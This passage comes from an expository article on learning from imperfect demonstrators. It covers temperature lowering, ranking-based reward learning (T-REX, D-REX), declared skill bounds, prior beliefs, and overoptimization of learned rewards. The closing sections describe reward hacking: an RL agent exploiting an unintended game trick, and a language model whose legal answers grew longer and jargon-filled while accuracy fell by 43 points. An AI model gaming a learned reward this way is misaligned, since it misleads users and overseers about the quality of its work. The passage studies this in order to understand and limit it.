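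Gleave and Toyer explain that the bonus for randomness lets the model treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which they consider important for modeling people. This assumption is reasonable for fitting the model, but an apprentice that lowers the temperature relies on it much more heavily, because the demonstrator's less common choices must then actually have been worse.

### When the majority is right

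There is good evidence that lowering the temperature can help an apprentice outperform its demonstrator. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to predict the choices of several experts. Such a model learns the average of the experts' choice probabilities. It can't do better than the best expert, because expected reward is linear in these probabilities. This is the same two-sided limit as in feature matching. But they prove that if a single expert usually acts optimally and otherwise picks at random, the model always does better than the expert at a low enough temperature. With several experts who are good at different things, lowering the temperature works like a majority vote.

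Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if low-temperature sampling, which acts like a majority vote among the players, removes occasional blunders. The third model didn't surpass its players, which they attribute to less variety in its data.

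*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states more exactly that such gains require the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. If most couriers take the long route because the short one has no signpost, the majority is wrong. When 60% of trips are long, the couriers average 0.412, and an apprentice that follows the majority every morning earns only 0.38.

Chess also has a clear objective. Everyone in the data presumably wanted to win, so a move that made losing more likely was almost always a mistake. A person's daily habits are harder to judge.

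### Learning from rankings

A ranking of the demonstrations can help distinguish mistakes from choices made for a reason. If the courier ranks short trips above long ones, the long trips were probably mistakes. A courier who took the long trips to visit the neighbor would rank those higher.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called T-REX. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. The probability that the model assigns to demonstration j being better than demonstration i is

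exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the predicted totals. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the learned reward. Unlike demonstrations alone, a strict ranking rules out a reward that is zero everywhere.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents and ranked them by true score. T-REX did better than the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four. When online workers ranked the demonstrations instead, their comparisons were 63% to 88% accurate, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

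In Hero, the remaining game with true rankings, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. Brown, Goo and colleagues think the learned reward probably extrapolated poorly. The learned reward also tracked the true one poorly in Q\*bert, yet the agent scored about 32,000, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. It had learned to lure an enemy off the edge, a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. The trick happened to earn points, but a learned reward that doesn't track the true one could equally well have favored a useless trick.

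The courier's garden shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose the shortcut through the flowerbed was open, but nobody took it. Ranking the short route above the long one is consistent with the rule that less walking is better, so an apprentice that optimizes this rule takes the shortcut and earns 0.18, less than it would on either ranked route. This can happen because optimization searches beyond the demonstrated behavior that a ranking compares.

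The regret bound from the second view limits how far an apprentice with imperfect weights can fall short of the best policy. The apprentice beats the demonstrator whenever its shortfall is smaller than the demonstrator's, so a weak demonstrator leaves more room for error in the weights. T-REX's demonstrators were partly trained agents that were easy to beat, so its success with them doesn't show that it would improve on a skilled person.

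Rankings also take effort to collect. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduces D-REX, which generates them automatically. It copies the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the noisier versions lower. If the third courier's long trips were mistakes, enough noise to make each choice a coin toss lowers the average from 0.428 to 0.42, so the ranking is right. But if each long trip earned an extra 0.2, the same noise raises the average from 0.508 to 0.52, and the ranking is backwards. Automatic rankings therefore can't be used to tell whether a demonstrator made a choice by mistake or for a good reason, because they are based on the assumption that the demonstrator's usual choices are better than random ones.

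*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. It also warns that the fixed learned reward that T-REX and D-REX optimize can mislead the agent in states that no demonstration covered.

### Declared skill and prior beliefs

More recent work relies on different kinds of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, someone declares an upper bound on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The learner keeps only the rewards consistent with every declared bound.

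Suppose the 60/40 courier is at most 0.032 below the best policy. If walking is bad, the courier loses 0.16 per unit of the walking weight h, so h can't be below −0.2. If walking is good, the loss is 0.24 per unit, so h can't be above 0.133. Adding a second courier, who goes short on 90% of mornings and is at most 0.01 below the best policy, lowers the upper limit on h to about 0.028. An apprentice that switches from the first courier's habit to always going short could then gain up to 0.032 but lose at most about 0.004.

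The switch is a good bet but not a guaranteed improvement, because both declarations allow h = 0, under which the first courier is already optimal. A limit on how bad a demonstrator can be never rules out that the demonstrator is perfect. To guarantee an improvement, the designer needs to know something that rules this out, such as that an hour's walk lowers the reward by at least 0.1. The switch would then gain at least 0.016.

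Kim and colleagues prove that their set of rewards can become almost exactly right in cases where soft-optimal fitting and ranking methods keep a fixed error. They also point out that rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good but specialize in different tasks. Their results depend on the declarations of skill being true, since overstating a demonstrator's skill can exclude the true reward. Whoever makes these declarations has to estimate each demonstrator's skill without knowing the reward that defines it.

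Designers can also start from a rough guess at the reward. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, look for a cost function c that minimizes

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the demonstrator's shortfall under c),

where ĉ is the designer's guess and α sets how much to trust it. A small α favors costs that make the demonstrator look nearly optimal, while a large one keeps c close to the guess.

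They tested this on a simulated shop that decides how much stock to order. The demonstrator greatly overestimated the cost of storage and ordered too little. Given a guess that was wrong about every cost but closer to the truth than the demonstrator's, the apprentice learned the optimal policy except at the five highest stock levels. In another test, with an exactly correct guess, the apprentice outperformed the demonstrator at every α. However, its performance barely changed as α increased, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the guess. When Junca and Leiva tried guesses with errors of up to 100%, the learned costs became less accurate, but these tests used an optimal demonstrator and measured errors in the costs instead of losses in value. They leave open how to choose α.

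If the designer can put a probability on each explanation, they can weigh the average gain from switching against the risk of a loss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that each of the third courier's long trips earned an extra 0.2, and an 80% chance that they were mistakes. Always going short then gains 0.016 on average, but a planner that considered only the worst case would reject the switch because it could lose 0.048. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose balancing the overall average against the average over some worst fraction of cases. Over the worst half, the gain from always going short is exactly zero, so a designer who cared only about that half would have no reason to switch. The designer has to get the 20% figure from somewhere other than the demonstrations.

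### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Even a reward that is right about most behavior can lead to bad results if an apprentice optimizes it hard enough. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, where researchers train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers and then use it to improve the language model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before optimization, the model gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The learned reward seems reliable because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But full optimization selects the third answer, which has the highest learned reward even though it is the worst of the three.

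A common way to optimize gradually is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In this example it gives the following averages:

| Answers generated | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The learned reward keeps rising, but true quality peaks at four answers and falls below its starting point at 19. The designer sees only the learned reward and so can't tell when to stop.

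*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) credits Gao and colleagues with measuring this pattern in 2023. True reward first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, then leveled off or fell. This divergence measures how much the choice probabilities have changed. It is 0 for an exact imitator and about 0.51 for an apprentice that switches from the 60/40 split to always going short. Most researchers now recommend limiting this divergence.

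Aouad and colleagues asked how the limit should depend on the amount of data. In their model, the true qualities of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average improvement is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. With no comparisons the bound is zero, which is an average-case version of the rule that an apprentice can't safely improve without information about the reward. With more data the designer can allow more divergence, but only in proportion to log M.

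To test this, a large reward model was used in place of human judges, and smaller ones were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true reward achievable with each small model closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. A fit to log M was nearly as good, and slightly better in some tests with noisy comparisons, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

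A limit on divergence doesn't always provide enough protection. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained for legal reasoning with an imperfect reward. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Accuracy on a smaller test had already dropped from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the measured divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit would have had to be even tighter than that to prevent the drop.

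An imperfect reward does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to the reward for every answer makes every reward wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so optimizing it does no harm. Errors do harm when they favor the behavior that optimization makes more common. In the courier example, an omitted purpose does harm because it affects exactly the trips that optimization removes.

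### How to find out whether departures are mistakes

Nearly all the evidence that an apprentice can surpass its demonstrator comes from tasks where the objective is known in advance. Chess players want to win, video games have scores, and Junca and Leiva gave their shopkeeper false beliefs about costs. The researchers could therefore be confident that the demonstrators' departures from the best policy were mistakes. These experiments show that an apprentice can remove mistakes, but they don't measure how often such departures are mistakes in ordinary human behavior.

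An informative experiment would use people with purposes that the feature list omits. Researchers could give each participant a delivery task hard enough to cause real errors and, privately, some extra errands with known payoffs. The apprentice would see only the trips and the listed features. Researchers would then gradually lower its temperature and measure its true reward, including the errands. If the reward kept rising to zero temperature for most participants, their departures from the best behavior on the listed features would be mainly mistakes, and optimizing beyond the demonstrator would be reasonable in similar tasks. If the reward peaked early, it would be safer to stay close to matching the demonstrator's features.

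The same experiment could compare sources of extra information that take people the same amount of time to provide. One group of apprentices would receive the signs of the reward weights, another rankings, and others declared skill levels or rough guesses at the weights. The researchers should count how often each method made an apprentice worse than its demonstrator, because an average could hide a few large losses.

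Outside the laboratory nobody knows the true payoffs, but the designer can ask the demonstrator to compare whole policies, which Lazzati and Metelli include among the kinds of feedback a learner can use. Before an apprentice stops taking the long route, the designer could show the courier both patterns, the usual 60/40 split and a short trip every morning, and ask which is better. A courier who had simply been careless would choose the short trips, and one who visits the neighbor could say so.
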